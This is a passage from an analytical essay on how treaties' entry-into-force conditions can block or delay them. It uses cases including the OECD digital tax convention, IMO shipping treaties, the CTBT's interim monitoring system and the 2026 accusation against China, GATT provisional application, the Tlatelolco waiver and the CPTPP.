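Governments have not adopted the convention, so no state can ratify it and the condition has never applied. They missed a deadline of June 2024. Early the next year, the OECD told G20 finance ministers that only one jurisdiction had objected to adopting the text that June. According to EY (2025), the co-chairs of the talks reported on 13 January 2025 that there was still no consensus. When negotiators work by consensus, any one of them can block the text before the entry-into-force clause matters, as India did in Geneva.

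The United States has since turned against much of the wider tax project. President Trump threatened to pull out of it in 2025, and Republican lawmakers proposed a "revenge tax" on foreign companies. The Fiscal Times' *Global Minimum Tax Deal Wins Approval, With Exemptions for US* (2026) reports that 147 countries settled a companion agreement on a 15 per cent minimum tax in January 2026, with exemptions for large American companies. Countries introduce that tax through their own laws, so the United States' leverage did not come from an entry-into-force clause. Its economic weight would probably have given it a strong bargaining position in the convention as well, however many points the table gave it.

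Talks on digital taxation continue, but it is unclear whether they concern the 2023 text. An OECD report in April, summarised by EY (2026), said that members were interested in resuming the discussion. Bloomberg Tax's *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks by Year-End* (2026) reports that seven large economies, including the United States, hope for a "shared understanding" of the problem by the end of 2026, which would still be far short of a treaty. Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reports that the participating countries have since asked the OECD for a plan to continue the work. The Tax Foundation, an American research group, judges in *Global Tax Agreement* that the convention's chance to settle the disputes over digital services taxes seems to have passed.

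Some of the work may move to the United Nations, which is negotiating its own tax convention, with a separate protocol on cross-border and digital services (Bajpai 2026, *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*). If governments revive the OECD text with its present clause, it will need the approval of two thirds of the US Senate, which the test-ban treaty failed to get in 1999.

### Weights that move: ballast water

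The OECD convention's points stay fixed until it enters into force. Two treaties from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, instead use measurements of each state's fleet at the time states ratify.

| | Ballast water | Ship recycling |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 2004 | May 2009 |
| Number of states required | 30 | 15 |
| Share of world tonnage required | 35% | 40% |
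| Further requirement | None | Members' recycling capacity at least 3% of their own tonnage |
| Condition met | 8 September 2016 | 26 June 2023 |
| Members at that point | 52 states, 35.14% | 22 states, 45.81% |
| Wait afterwards | 12 months | 24 months |
| In force | 8 September 2017 | 26 June 2025 |

The ballast water convention had far more than the 30 states it needed, but for the last year before it met its conditions, those states held just under the required 35 per cent of world merchant tonnage. Indonesia ratified in November 2015, and for a while it looked as if this might be enough. According to the trade publication Seatrade Maritime, Indonesia's fleet turned out to be smaller than the documents had shown.

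When Finland joined the following September, the total tonnage was again so close to the threshold that nobody could be sure whether it had been met. PortNews reported that the IMO would calculate the tonnage later that month, and that the result would determine when the convention took effect. According to IMO (2016), Finland brought the total to 35.1441 per cent.

That is a margin of less than a sixth of a percentage point. If the world fleet had been 0.42 per cent larger, with all the extra ships registered outside the member states, the members would have fallen just short. Shipowners can move vessels from one country's register to another's, often because of taxes or fees. These moves, and deliveries of new ships, can change the members' share even if no government changes its position on ballast water. In principle, owners who dislike a treaty could delay it by moving their ships, though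 there is no sign that they did so here.

Ships needed treatment systems to comply, but for twelve years neither their owners nor the manufacturers knew when the obligation would begin. This uncertainty also makes step 2 of the test less reliable, because a state that is not required when negotiators adopt the text may become required as its register grows.

Fixed figures avoid all this, but they go out of date. A table of 2004 fleets would have given everyone a definite target, and by 2016 it would still have counted ships that had long since left some states' registers. The Paris Agreement used fixed figures despite this drawback, including 2005 emissions for China. Fixed figures make sense when the wait is likely to be short or when the states with large weights might argue over the data. Moving figures suit a treaty that may wait many years and whose effect depends on covering the industry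 as it stands when the rules start.

A clause that uses moving figures can still remove some of the doubt by naming the body that calculates the shares and the register it must use. It can also set when the figures apply, for example by using those published each January for every ratification that year. Governments would then know before depositing a ratification whether it would complete the condition.

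### A ratification that makes the condition harder to meet

The Hong Kong Convention covers ship recycling, the dangerous and polluting work of breaking up old ships. It needs both the countries where ships are registered and the countries where they are broken up. If only the first group joined, their ships would have few approved yards to go to. IMO's *Hong Kong Convention set to enter into force* (2023) sets out the three requirements, which reflect this need for both groups.

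The recycling requirement is unusual because the required capacity depends on which states have joined. Members' yards must be able to recycle at least 3 per cent of the members' combined fleet each year. If members hold the minimum 40 per cent of world tonnage, that is 1.2 per cent of the world fleet. Bureau Veritas' *Entry Into force of IMO Hong Kong ship recycling Convention* (2023) reported that members held 45.81 per cent when the condition was met, which puts the required capacity at 1.37 per cent.

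A new member can therefore help meet one part of the condition while causing another to fail. Suppose the members have 35 per cent of world tonnage and yards able to take 1.3 per cent of the world fleet. They have more than the 1.05 per cent capacity they need, but too little tonnage. A state with 10 per cent of world tonnage and no yards then joins. The members now have enough tonnage, at 45 per cent, but the capacity they need has risen to 1.35 per cent, which is more than they have. Removing states one at a time would not reveal this problem, so a drafter using a formula like this also has to test what happens when states join.

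The yards are also concentrated in a few countries. According to Maritime Gateway's *IMO ship recycling rules come into force in 2025*, about 90 per cent of ship recycling takes place in Bangladesh, China, India, Pakistan and Turkey. If capacity is spread in the same way, those five could have blocked the treaty together. Yards elsewhere, with a tenth of the world's capacity, could provide the required capacity of 1.2 per cent of the world fleet only if all yards together could recycle 12 per cent of the fleet every year. Ships commonly sail for twenty years or more, so the industry needs far less capacity than that. The treaty's text names none of the five countries, and its 3 per cent requirement looks small enough to be harmless.

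Bangladesh, one of the largest ship recyclers, and Liberia, which has one of the largest ship registers, completed the condition on the same day, 26 June 2023. The IMO and Norway had been helping Bangladesh through a joint ship-recycling project since 2015. This fits the statistical finding that assistance attracts members, though Bangladesh may have had other reasons to join.

Meeting the condition took fourteen years, and the 24-month wait added two more. It is hard to say how much of the delay the formula caused, since some governments would have been slow to ratify under any clause. IMO's *Hong Kong Convention entry into force* says that several recycling countries were already applying the technical standards voluntarily before entry into force. It lists 24 parties with 57.15 per cent of world tonnage, including every large recycler except China.

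### Two combinations that worked

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. To enter into force, it needed ratification by the three states whose governments it named as depositaries (the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom) and by any forty other signatories.

All three wanted the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union had written much of the text together. The treaty preserved their lead over nearly everyone else and set no deadline for their own duty to negotiate on disarmament. The two rivals also deposited their ratifications on the day the treaty entered into force, so neither was bound before the other.

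The list did not include the states that the three were most eager to restrain. West Germany ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976. If the treaty had required every country thought capable of building a bomb to ratify, India alone could have kept it from entering into force, as it has helped to do with the test ban.

The Montreal Protocol could enter into force only if its members represented two thirds of 1986 consumption, so states that together accounted for more than a third could block it. The United States and the European Community together made up well over a third.

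The clause, in the United Nations Environment Programme's *Article 16*, also contains an easily missed reference to Article 17(1) of the protocol's parent convention, which required twenty ratifications of that convention. The protocol therefore depended on those twenty ratifications as well as eleven of its own. If states had not met all the conditions by the planned date, the protocol would have entered into force on the ninetieth day after they met them.

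The large consumers had good reasons to ratify. American officials expected the benefits, mainly fewer skin cancers, to be far greater than the cost of replacing the chemicals. A few companies made most of the supply, and the largest, DuPont, had come to support international limits. The protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, so a country that stayed out risked losing markets and supplies. Developing countries, many of which used little, got ten extra years to comply, and their ratification was not necessary to reach the two-thirds threshold.

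In both treaties, the states that could block entry into force had pushed for an agreement or stood to gain most from it. In the test-ban treaty, several of the states that could block were governments the others wanted to restrain. That difference probably explains the outcomes better than whether a formula names states or uses percentages. Two successes are too few to prove this, and states this willing might have brought their treaties into force under almost any formula.

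### Naming a state or requiring it through arithmetic

If the test shows that one state is required, and the negotiators want this, they can name the state in the clause or rely on the numerical threshold alone. The OECD draft relied on a threshold, but it could have asked for "30 states, including the United States", with a lower points requirement for the others. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, also relied on a threshold, set at a level of economic output that could not be reached without the United States.

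Readers can see which states a treaty depends on more easily when it names them than when it uses a formula. The OECD's *The Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One* (2023), an overview with the same title as the draft, describes the condition as 30 states accounting for at least 60 per cent of the parent companies. A member of parliament in Denmark or Mexico could read that sentence without realising that the treaty could not enter into force unless the US Senate approved it. Specialists are more likely to notice. OECD Pillars' *OECD Releases Pillar One Amount A Multilateral Convention* (2023), an article on a tax website, called the United States "a determining factor" almost as soon as the draft appeared. The people who miss this are mostly the legislators and voters who have to approve the treaty.

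However, naming a state can offend it, as the test-ban treaty's list offended India. A percentage threshold lets a government join without appearing to give in to anyone, and lets the others avoid saying publicly that they distrust it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty identified its three required states more tactfully, by making them the treaty's depositaries. That works for states that are proud to lead, but India seems unlikely to have accepted such a role in 1996.

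A numerical formula is usually more adaptable than naming states, because other states can make up for one that refuses. Under the Paris formula, they could have made up for almost any large emitter. But no combination of states can replace the United States' 486 points out of 999, so the OECD formula is as rigid as naming the United States. Its fixed points make it more rigid still. If half the American companies on the list moved their headquarters abroad before the convention entered into force, the United States would still hold 486 points and its participation would still be required. A formula with moving weights would stop requiring its participation once its share fell to 40 per cent.

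A formula carries a greater risk of error than a list, because everyone can see which states a list names, even if they are the wrong ones. A formula can give a veto to a state that nobody had in mind, as Kyoto's did to Russia. It can also depend on faulty data, like the records of Indonesia's fleet, or combine requirements that work against each other, like those for ship recycling. Negotiators can catch most of these mistakes by publishing the test results with the draft, including every required state and the smallest blocking groups. They would also learn, before the text is final, whether any government objects to being named.

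## Providing for the period before entry into force

Even if a drafter tests a condition thoroughly, the treaty may take many years to enter into force. During that time, a signatory may be tempted to do what the treaty would prohibit, and someone has to pay for the equipment and inspectors it will need. General treaty law helps a little, but most of what makes the test ban useful today comes from arrangements its signatories made themselves.

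### What a signature forbids

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a signatory's duty not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose ends once the signatory makes clear that it will not join. For a state that has ratified, the duty ends if entry into force is unduly delayed.

The convention doesn't define an undue delay. Thirty years is long by any ordinary standard, though governments that ratified the test ban knew that Article XIV might cause such a delay. If the delay is undue, this rule may oddly leave the states that ratified freer to test than China or the United States, which only signed. A lawyer could answer that nearly all the ratifying states signed first and are still bound by their signatures. No court has ruled on this for the test ban.

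The clearest way for a signatory to end its duty is to write to the depositary. The administration of George W. Bush did this in May 2002 for the statute of the International Criminal Court. It sent no such letter for the test ban and said only that it would not seek ratification. DiNanno, who later became the State Department's senior arms control official, argued in *America Needs to Rethink Its Commitments to the CTBTO* that this statement was enough to end the duty, and that no later president could restore the duty without ratifying the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by campaign groups, takes the opposite view, that the treaty's purpose legally binds all 187 states that had signed by then.

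The campaigners have the better case, though not an overwhelming one. In September 2016 the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States, jointly stated that a nuclear test would "defeat the object or purpose of the treaty". *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) reports that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2025 that their government "is not currently pursuing CTBT ratification", which does not rule out ratifying it later. However, the United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, although it accepts much of it as customary law.

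Lawyers also disagree about which acts Article 18 forbids. On a narrow reading, it covers only acts that would make the treaty impossible or pointless to carry out later. The usual example is a state that agrees to return a painting and burns it before the agreement takes effect. This reading would not cover a single nuclear test, because the state could still stop testing on the day the treaty binds it. A broader reading would cover it, because the test ban exists to prevent the development of new weapons and a government keeps what it learns from a test. The five powers took the broader view in 2016.

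Even under the broader reading of Article 18, a signatory may dig tunnels at a test site or run experiments that produce no chain reaction. Article 18 does not require it to pay for monitoring stations or admit inspectors. Nor does the article apply to India, Pakistan or North Korea, which never signed.

### Clauses that can start early

Under Article 24(4) of the United Nations convention, some of a treaty's clauses apply from its adoption. These include the entry-into-force condition and the clauses on how states consent, on reservations, on the depositary's work and on "other matters arising necessarily before the entry into force". States can therefore use the test ban treaty's procedures for signing and ratifying, and hold the conferences it provides for on speeding up ratification, of which there had been fourteen by the end of 2025. Article 24(4) does not make the ban itself apply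 early, because the ban is not a procedural matter.

Article 25 goes further by letting states apply all or part of a treaty provisionally if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. The obligations are then binding, but a state can usually end them by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. Governments have sometimes underestimated these obligations. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors, and applied it provisionally but never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion under the treaty to former owners of the oil company Yukos.

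The test-ban treaty has no clause on provisional application, and its signatories have not acted on proposals to bring it into force provisionally.

### What the test-ban signatories built

The signatories instead created a Preparatory Commission by their own resolution on 19 November 1996, eight weeks after the treaty opened for signature. Its secretariat began work in Vienna the following March. Because the treaty requires its verification system to be ready when the treaty enters into force, the commission had reason to build the system in advance and run it as a trial.

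The trial is now close to a full service. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the commission had certified 293 of the 321 planned monitoring stations and 14 of the 16 laboratories by the end of 2025. Some stations record vibrations in the ground, oceans and air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. They send their measurements to a data centre in Vienna, which passes them on to the signatories with its own analysis. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

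States that have not ratified also take part. In 2025 the commission certified a station in China and trained station operators in Russia. The United States contributed analysis software and supported the work with money or services.

But much of this depends on goodwill. Of the 89 states that host facilities, only 50 have signed an agreement with the commission on matters such as maintenance and customs, and 42 of those agreements are in force. DiNanno writes that a Russian station shut down in 2019 after a failed test of a nuclear-powered missile, possibly to hide the fallout. PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, notes that the State Department accused China in 2020 of blocking access to data from its seismic sensors. Both accusations come from American critics of the two governments, but they point to a weakness in the arrangement. The commission can ask a host to switch a station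 back on but has little means of forcing the host to comply.

Each recognised nuclear power has also promised not to test, under moratoria that date from the 1990s. India and Pakistan made similar promises in 1998, after their own tests, and North Korea announced one in 2018. Moratoria can cover states that never signed the treaty, which Article 18 does not. However, a moratorium is only a policy, and a government can end it at any time without giving notice or reasons.

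The UN Security Council added its support on 23 September 2016 with resolution 2310, its first devoted to the test ban. The resolution called on the required states that had not ratified to do so, and urged all states to give the commission money and technical help. It also recognised the five powers' statement on object and purpose. The resolution did not prohibit testing, although the Council has the power to do so and used it against North Korea in 2006.

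According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Republicans in Congress also responded to the resolution by introducing bills, after it passed and again the following year, to cut off American money for everything the commission does except the monitoring system. The House of Representatives added the second version to its annual defence bill. Some members of Congress evidently saw the resolution as a way round the Senate, and any interim arrangement that looks too much like the treaty itself risks being seen that way.

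### What is missing

| Part of the verification system | Can states use it before entry into force? |
|---|---|
| Monitoring stations and data centre | Yes, on a provisional basis |
| Procedure for demanding an explanation from another state | No |
| On-site inspection | No |
| Penalties for a violation | No |

Inspection is the largest gap. With the treaty in force, the Executive Council would have 96 hours to decide on a member's request for an inspection, and inspectors would have to arrive within six days of the request. They would need to arrive quickly because the evidence fades. Argon-37, a gas inspectors look for, forms when neutrons from an explosion strike calcium in the soil, and half of it decays every 35 days.

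The commission has prepared for inspections as far as it can. By the end of 2025 it had 236 people from 74 states on its training lists. It calls exercise participants "surrogate inspectors" because there can be no real inspectors until the treaty enters into force. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) describes a rehearsal that ran from 10 October to 20 November, with about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment. The exercise, the first on this scale since 2014, had been delayed after Sri Lanka withdrew as host. The signatories are still drafting the manual that inspectors would follow.

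### The accusation against China

On 30 October 2025 President Trump said that the United States would resume testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. At first it was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or flights of missiles designed to carry warheads. When Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, it said that it would test if the United States did.

On 6 February 2026, DiNanno, by then in office, accused China at the Conference on Disarmament of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and hiding it by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking its obligations as a signatory. The charge was awkward for DiNanno because he had earlier argued that the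 American signature no longer created obligations.

The same day, the head of the CTBTO, Robert Floyd, said that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at the time in question (CTBTO 2026). American officials then said that a station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event near Lop Nur, China's old test site, and called it a probable explosion. On 17 February the CTBTO (2026) confirmed that the network had picked up "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart".

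The two statements are compatible. The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. Floyd said these events were far smaller and that the data could not show what caused them. So the network had not missed a large test, but it could not rule out a small or well-muffled one.

Decoupling makes this harder. A 2012 US National Academies study cited by Liang found that a cavity in salt once reduced the apparent force of an explosion 70-fold, while a cavity in hard rock might reduce it 20- to 40-fold. A 400-tonne test in rock would then look like a 10- to 20-tonne test. Experts disagree about which figure applies to Lop Nur. Liang notes that China's past tests there were in granite or other rock, whereas Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, describe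 the site as a salt lake well suited to decoupling.

Outside researchers could not settle the matter either. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology institute, found a signal at the right time whose wave pattern could fit an explosion, but it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation because, it warned, earthquakes can produce the same pattern when only one good station records them. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images taken in March 2020 and three days after the alleged test. They saw no significant change around the northern tunnels, but they would have missed a test elsewhere on the site or one that left no visible trace. The American government may have more conclusive secret intelligence. According to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), the official who presented the seismic evidence declined to say whether it had any.

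China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to start testing again. It did not comment on the seismic events, and nothing obliged it to. Had the treaty been in force, other members could have demanded an explanation and then an inspection.

An inspection might have helped in the summer of 2020, but by 2026 it would probably have been too late. By then, almost sixty half-lives of argon-37 had passed, so inspectors would have had to look for other traces, such as a cavity or longer-lived radioactive material. They would also have had to choose where to look, because the network's estimated locations for the two events are about 59 kilometres apart and the treaty limits an inspection area to 50 kilometres in any direction.

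The definition of a test would also cause problems. Rodgers and Bermudez point out that the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. Liang and the Arms Control Association reply that the five nuclear powers all understand the ban to cover any self-sustaining chain reaction. But this shared understanding is of limited use if nobody outside the laboratory can tell whether a very small experiment produced such a reaction.

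The interim system did better at discouraging large tests than at resolving suspicions about small ones. In *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a September talk published by the Arms Control Association, the association's director, Daryl Kimball, said the Trump administration had taken no active steps towards explosive testing that year, though he believed it was still considering it. Public and congressional opposition and the fear of setting off Russian and Chinese tests may explain this restraint better than anything in the treaty. Still, within hours of the accusation, the network gave governments information that neither Washington nor Beijing controlled.

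Some measures could narrow the gap before the treaty enters into force. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the agency that maintains American warheads, proposed that the United States, Russia and China bring radiation detectors to each other's underground experiments. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest reciprocal visits to the three countries' test sites. Campaigners asked for something similar in 2005, but some governments dismissed it as premature. These measures need only the consent of the countries concerned, but those countries have not ratified the treaty.

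### Paying for a long wait

The signatories finance the commission through assessed contributions, and its budget for 2025 was about $139.3 million. By the end of that year the commission had collected about 84 per cent of the contributions due, down from about 95 per cent in 2024, and only 104 states had paid in full. If the contributions due roughly matched the budget, about $22 million was still unpaid.

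The signatories also froze the budget for 2026 and 2027, so inflation will reduce what it can buy. The European Union has said the freeze threatens the upkeep of the monitoring stations, and in August it again pressed states in arrears to pay, as The Brussels Times reported.

Upkeep costs more as the wait gets longer. The commission has extended the life of much of its equipment, but it warns that it cannot do so indefinitely. In 2025 it worked on 62 projects to replace or rebuild parts of certified facilities, and it plans to repair an undersea cable off Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean. States gave up $12.4 million of an earlier cash surplus to help, most of it for the stations, but that will not pay for the next round of replacements.

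The system also depends heavily on the United States, which has not ratified the treaty but paid 22 per cent of the budget in 2016. The Washington Times (2007) reported that the United States had lost its vote in the organisation because it owed $38 million, and that officials feared other countries would copy it. DiNanno's essay put the American payment at $29 million a year and proposed attaching conditions to it. A required state that pays for much of the interim system can therefore weaken that system as well as keep the treaty from entering into force.

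### A trade agreement that never entered into force

For almost half a century, governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) provisionally instead of bringing it into force. Twenty-three governments negotiated the agreement in Geneva in 1947. Under Article XXVI, it would enter into force once the governments that had accepted it accounted for 85 per cent of the group's foreign trade. The United States and the United Kingdom with its territories each had about a quarter of that trade, so either could prevent the agreement from entering into force.

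The negotiators did not expect to need this clause for long, since they were also planning an International Trade Organization that would take over the agreement's rules. They wanted to start cutting tariffs at once, before the details leaked and traders began holding back orders. Congress had already authorized the American president to cut tariffs, but not to change other trade laws.

A short Protocol of Provisional Application solved both problems. Eight governments, including those of the United States and Britain, applied the agreement from 1 January 1948, and the others soon followed. They applied the tariff cuts and the rule of equal treatment in full, but had to follow the rules on matters such as subsidies and import quotas only as far as their existing laws allowed. Any government could leave on sixty days' notice, compared with six months under the agreement itself.

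The Truman administration gave up on the International Trade Organization in 1950, when it was clear that Congress would not approve it. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade never met its 85 per cent condition for entry into force, and hardly any government formally accepted it. Members still held eight rounds of negotiations under the agreement, and more than 120 countries had joined by the time the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

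A drawback of provisional application was that the exception for existing laws let the United States tax subsidised imports without the proof of harm to an American industry that the agreement otherwise required. The United States kept this privilege until 1979. Negotiators had meant the exception to be temporary, but it survived because the planned permanent treaty never took effect.

The agreement suited this treatment better than most treaties. Members gained from lower tariffs immediately, and could raise their own again if another member broke its promises. They could also find out what a customs office was charging without inspectors. A government that stops nuclear testing while a rival secretly continues has no such easy remedy.

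### Whether interim benefits weaken the pressure to ratify

Supporters of the test ban's interim system argue that it already delivers most of what the treaty promised. In an October talk also titled *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026), Kimball said that the monitoring system works better than the negotiators expected and that no state is openly violating the ban. Governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before 1996 and about ten afterwards.

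That comparison overstates the interim system's effect, because several moratoria are older than the treaty. But the system probably deserves some credit, because a government that tests a new bomb of any size now expects the world to know within hours and cannot dismiss the evidence as American propaganda.

The opposing argument is that an interim system that works this well leaves governments little reason to ratify. The United States, China, Russia, Egypt, Iran and Israel can take part in the commission's decisions and receive its data as signatories. Ratification would mainly add the possibility of inspections on their own territory and a formal procedure for leaving. A government that wants to monitor its rivals while keeping its own options open may prefer the current arrangement. DiNanno, who opposes the treaty, complains that an "interim" body has lasted for nearly three decades,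 but a supporter could make the same complaint.

The trade agreement supports this argument, since few members formally accepted the text once they had the tariff cuts. The evidence from the test ban is weaker. India and Pakistan have no seat in the commission and still have not joined the treaty, so exclusion does not seem to create much pressure. The other missing states mostly cite a rival as their reason for not ratifying, and closing the data centre would not change that. The interim system has also weakened American senators' 1999 argument that cheating could go undetected.

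Running the monitoring network provisionally may have its larger effect on the states that have ratified. They have a working network to protect, and reopening the text could put it at risk. That makes the wait easier to tolerate and may help explain why they have put up with Article XIV for so long.

### What to write into the treaty

A treaty can state what its signatories must not do during the wait, rather than leave this to Article 18. In a test ban, a sentence forbidding any self-sustaining chain reaction from the day of signature would have removed most of the dispute over the treaty's object and purpose. The clause should also specify how a signatory can end this duty, for example by giving the depositary six months' written notice. Some governments will refuse to sign on those terms, and it is better for other states to learn this before they rely on those governments' restraint.

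Inexpensive, unintrusive procedures are good candidates for provisional application. For example, a duty to answer questions about a suspicious event within a fixed number of days requires no inspectors or access to secret sites. If the test-ban signatories had provisionally applied their clarification procedure, other governments could have asked China about the two seismic events years ago. China might not have given a convincing answer, but a refusal would have been informative.

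Inspections are harder to provide for before entry into force, because parliaments may object to admitting foreign inspectors under a treaty they have not approved. The text could let each state accept inspections early by a separate declaration. A state that did so could inspect only others that had made the same declaration, which would put rivals on equal terms. The states that cause most concern may well decline to make the declaration, so drafters should not rely on this clause as a substitute for entry into force.

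The budget should cover replacing equipment from the start, because a network built for a short wait may wear out before the treaty enters into force. The network is also safer if no single required state pays for a part that the others could not take over.

Finally, the drafter can reserve something for states that ratify, such as seats on the budget-setting body after the first ten years. Withholding data from the others would be riskier, since a state that loses access may switch off the stations it hosts. A review of the interim system every five years is safer than an expiry date. An expiry date would put pressure on the states whose ratification is still needed, but it would also let any one of them end the system by waiting until the date passed.

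## Ending a deadlock when a required state stays out

When governments that have ratified a treaty no longer want to wait for the missing states, they can go ahead without them or change the treaty until those states are willing to join. Both options are much easier if the drafters planned for a deadlock.

### A right to waive the condition

The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean, opened for signature in February 1967 with strict conditions for entry into force. Every state in the region had to ratify it, and outside powers had to ratify two protocols, one for countries with territories in the region and one for countries with nuclear weapons. Members also had to conclude inspection agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

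However, Article 28 gave each signatory an "imprescriptible right to waive, wholly or in part" these requirements. A state could do this by declaration when it deposited its ratification, or later, and the treaty then applied to all the states that had done so. Koplow (2017), in *Sherlock Holmes Meets Rube Goldberg*, a law article on how to rescue the test ban, traces the clause to a compromise between Brazil and Mexico, which disagreed about how strict the condition should be.

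Most states used the waiver, so the treaty took effect at different times for different countries. Koplow dates its entry into force to April 1968, while NTI, an American research group, gives 25 April 1969. The later date is apparently when the treaty reached the eleven members it needed to set up its own agency. Within eight years of signature it was in force for about three quarters of the eligible states, and *Latin America Nuclear Free Zone Treaty (1967)* lists 23 members at the start of 1989.

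The waiver did not bring in Argentina and Brazil, whose nuclear programmes worried other governments most. Argentina signed but did not ratify. Brazil and Chile ratified without using the waiver, so they could claim to support the treaty without having to comply with it. All three joined fully in 1994, after civilian governments had replaced military ones and Argentina and Brazil had begun inspecting each other's nuclear sites. Cuba followed in 2002, and the treaty then applied to all 33 states in the region. Without the waiver, no state would have had to comply until that year, 35 years after the treaty opened for signature.

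Starting early also let the members use the treaty's amendment procedure. In 1992 they changed the inspection rules to meet objections from Argentina, Brazil and Chile. States that have ratified the test ban do not have this option.

The waiver suited the region because most governments there had no weapons to give up and lost little by starting the treaty without Brazil. A government that felt threatened could keep the original condition for itself.

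### A new treaty with a new condition

Twelve countries signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade agreement in February 2016. For the first two years, it could enter into force only if all twelve ratified. After that, six would be enough if they had produced at least 85 per cent of the group's economic output in 2013. The United States had produced about 60 per cent and Japan about 18, so no group of countries could reach 85 per cent without both.

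President Trump withdrew the United States from the Trans-Pacific Partnership in January 2017. The remaining eleven countries had only about 40 per cent of the group's output, so the agreement could not enter into force even if all of them ratified it.

Eleven states signed a short second treaty, the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, in Chile on 8 March 2018. Article 1 incorporates almost all of the original Trans-Pacific Partnership by reference but leaves out its entry-into-force clause. Under Article 3, the new agreement would enter into force 60 days after six signatories, or half of them if that was fewer, had completed their domestic procedures. With eleven signatories, half, rounded up, was also six. It would have been a lower threshold only if fewer states had signed.

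The new clause did not make any state's ratification essential. Australia became the sixth state to complete its procedures on 31 October 2018, after Canada, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand and Singapore. The agreement entered into force for these six on 30 December, 23 months after the American withdrawal. The other five of the eleven had all joined by July 2023.

The remaining members lost better access to the American market, which had been the main attraction for several of them. They also suspended 22 provisions, many of them on patents and copyright, that they had accepted largely to satisfy the United States. The suspended provisions stay in the text, so members could restore them if the United States came back.

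This remedy worked quickly because the eleven still gained from trading with each other and could withhold those gains from outsiders. American farmers soon faced higher tariffs in Japan than their Australian and Canadian competitors, and the United States negotiated a separate trade deal with Japan that took effect in January 2020. Members of a test-ban treaty have few comparable benefits to withhold from a state that stays out.

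### Changing the terms to win the holdouts

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea received the last of its sixty required ratifications in November 1993, so no state could block it any longer. But almost all the states that had ratified were developing countries. The industrial countries, which had the money and technology to mine the deep seabed, had not joined. The United States had refused to sign in 1982 because of Part XI, the convention's rules on seabed mining.

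Governments had a year before the convention took effect. They could not formally amend it before then, and its amendment procedures would have been slow afterwards. Instead they negotiated a separate agreement on "implementing" Part XI, concluded on 28 July 1994, which in fact rewrote much of it. Koplow lists the main changes:

- The United States would have more power in the bodies that run seabed mining.
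- The limits on how much companies could mine disappeared.
- Companies had weaker duties to share their technology.
- Mining fees fell.

The negotiators also tried to spare governments a second round of parliamentary votes. A state that had already ratified the convention could sign the new agreement and let it take effect after twelve months without ratifying again, and sixteen states did so.

To enter into force, the agreement needed forty states to join, including at least seven that had invested early in exploring the seabed. At least five of those early investors had to be developed countries. The agreement met this condition only in 1996, but the delay mattered little because states had been applying it provisionally since 16 November 1994, the day the convention entered into force.

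Most of the holdouts accepted the new terms. Germany and Australia joined by the end of 1994, and Japan, France, China, Russia and the United Kingdom followed by the end of 1997. But the United States, whose objections had done most to shape the agreement, applied it provisionally for four years and then stopped because the Senate had not approved it. Developing countries had given up terms they had spent a decade negotiating and could not get them back. As with the concessions to Russia over Kyoto, other governments could conclude that holding out wins better terms.

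By 2016, about eighteen states had joined the original convention but not the 1994 agreement that changed its mining rules. They could in principle have insisted on the old rules, but they have not, and everyone works under the new ones.

*Beyond Article XIV* (Johnson, 2003) says instead that provisional application convinced mining companies they could not overturn the rules, and that the missing ratifications then arrived. The dates do not support this, since the convention had its sixty ratifications before governments concluded the agreement. The agreement also gave the companies much of what they wanted.

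Governments had used a similar method for a 1973 convention on pollution from ships, which needed ratification by fifteen states with half of the world's merchant tonnage. By 1976 only Jordan, Kenya and Tunisia had ratified, with less than 1 per cent of the tonnage. After a series of tanker accidents, governments absorbed the convention into a 1978 protocol that gave states several more years to prepare for the convention's rules on chemicals. They kept the same condition, and enough states ratified for the combined treaty to enter into force in 1983.

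Changing a treaty's terms can also create a new deadlock. The United States and Russia agreed in 1997 to extend the deadlines in START II, a treaty to cut their nuclear arsenals. The US Senate had approved the original text but never voted on the extension, and the treaty never entered into force.

### What conferences on delay have produced

The test-ban treaty's conferences on speeding up ratification, held under Article XIV(2), decide by consensus on "measures consistent with international law". Johnson explains that the idea began as a proposal for a conference that could waive the requirement that all 44 listed states ratify. Some delegations opposed the proposal early on, and the negotiators dropped it. Near the end of the talks, Canada, Austria and others revived the idea of a conference, but without the power to waive the requirement.

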